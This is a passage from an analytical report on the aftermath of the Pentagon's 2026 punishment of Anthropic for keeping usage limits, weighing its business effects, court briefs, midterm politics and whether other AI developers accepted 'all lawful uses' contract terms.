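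These figures do not show that refusing was good for business, because Anthropic was selling better models to a fast-growing market and nobody knows how many customers chose it because of the dispute. They also do not show that the company exaggerated when it told Lin that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, since her injunction blocked the broadest ones from early April. But a loss of that size would not have ruined a company that took in about $33 billion in nine months. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts.

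Customers had more influence over OpenAI than over the government. OpenAI obtained the extra clause against domestic surveillance on 2 March, three days after signing its Pentagon deal, while some users were leaving in protest. The timing suggests that the protest helped. If so, the clause may be the closest that public anger came to winning a concession from the Pentagon, although it went to the company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

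Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic within four days of its petition to the appeals court. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Technology trade groups also filed briefs there, but no leading AI developer did so under its own name.

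The political cost didn't make the Pentagon's job much harder. In 2018 the military lost a supplier when Google's employees persuaded the company to give up Project Maven. But in 2026 OpenAI and Google kept supplying the Pentagon even though some of their staff supported Anthropic in court. Other companies made Anthropic's punishment worse. McNamee describes defence technology firms dropping Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, before any judge had ruled on whether they had to.

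### Did voters punish anyone?

Trump's party lost both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, but the dispute with Anthropic probably had very little to do with it. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* lists their main themes as lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, not military contracts.

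*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters had many other reasons to turn against the administration, including an unpopular war. Trump and Hegseth were not on the ballot, so anyone who wanted to punish them for the designation could only vote against other Republicans.

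The election results could still affect how politicians handle the next dispute of this kind, even if no seat changed hands over this one. Transformer found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly while groups favouring AI safety did well, and it thinks strong AI laws have become much more likely. Politicians who draw the same conclusion may take the next dispute more seriously. But voters who want tighter control of AI companies won't necessarily side with a company against the government, and many would be happy to see the government overrule Anthropic on something else.

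The administration also faces a Congress that can investigate it, which is a real political cost. But that cost came from an election fought over other issues, eight months after the designation, and by early December it had not led the Pentagon to change its position.

### Did other developers take the warning?

Michael told Kelly that every other major AI company accepted the "all lawful uses" term after the government punished Anthropic. No other leading developer appears to have publicly refused it since.

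This is what we would expect if the punishment had frightened the companies. But Owen Daniels thought Google, Meta and xAI had already been willing to accept the term, so fear may not have been what persuaded them. His account and Michael's can both be true if the companies decided earlier and signed later. They also had a commercial motive, since Anthropic's removal left the military's most sensitive work open to competitors.

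OpenAI kept some limits, mostly within existing law. The limits other companies kept are harder to determine. The Pentagon had told Senator Warren little about the safeguards in its contracts, and The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes those records. A company may have negotiated a useful restriction in private and, having seen what happened to Anthropic, have good reason not to disclose it.

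Draft contracts from before and after 27 February would be the best evidence that punishing Anthropic deterred other developers. If a developer had asked for a ban on domestic surveillance in January and dropped the request in March, fear would be a likely reason. If it had never asked, the punishment probably had no effect on it. A future refusal would also be informative, especially from a company that depends on government work more than Anthropic did.

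Anthropic kept its two limits despite the punishment, but the Pentagon got its terms from everyone else it needed. In its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer deciding whether to refuse now has to consider both that ruling and what happened in February, and public support in polls would not protect it from either.
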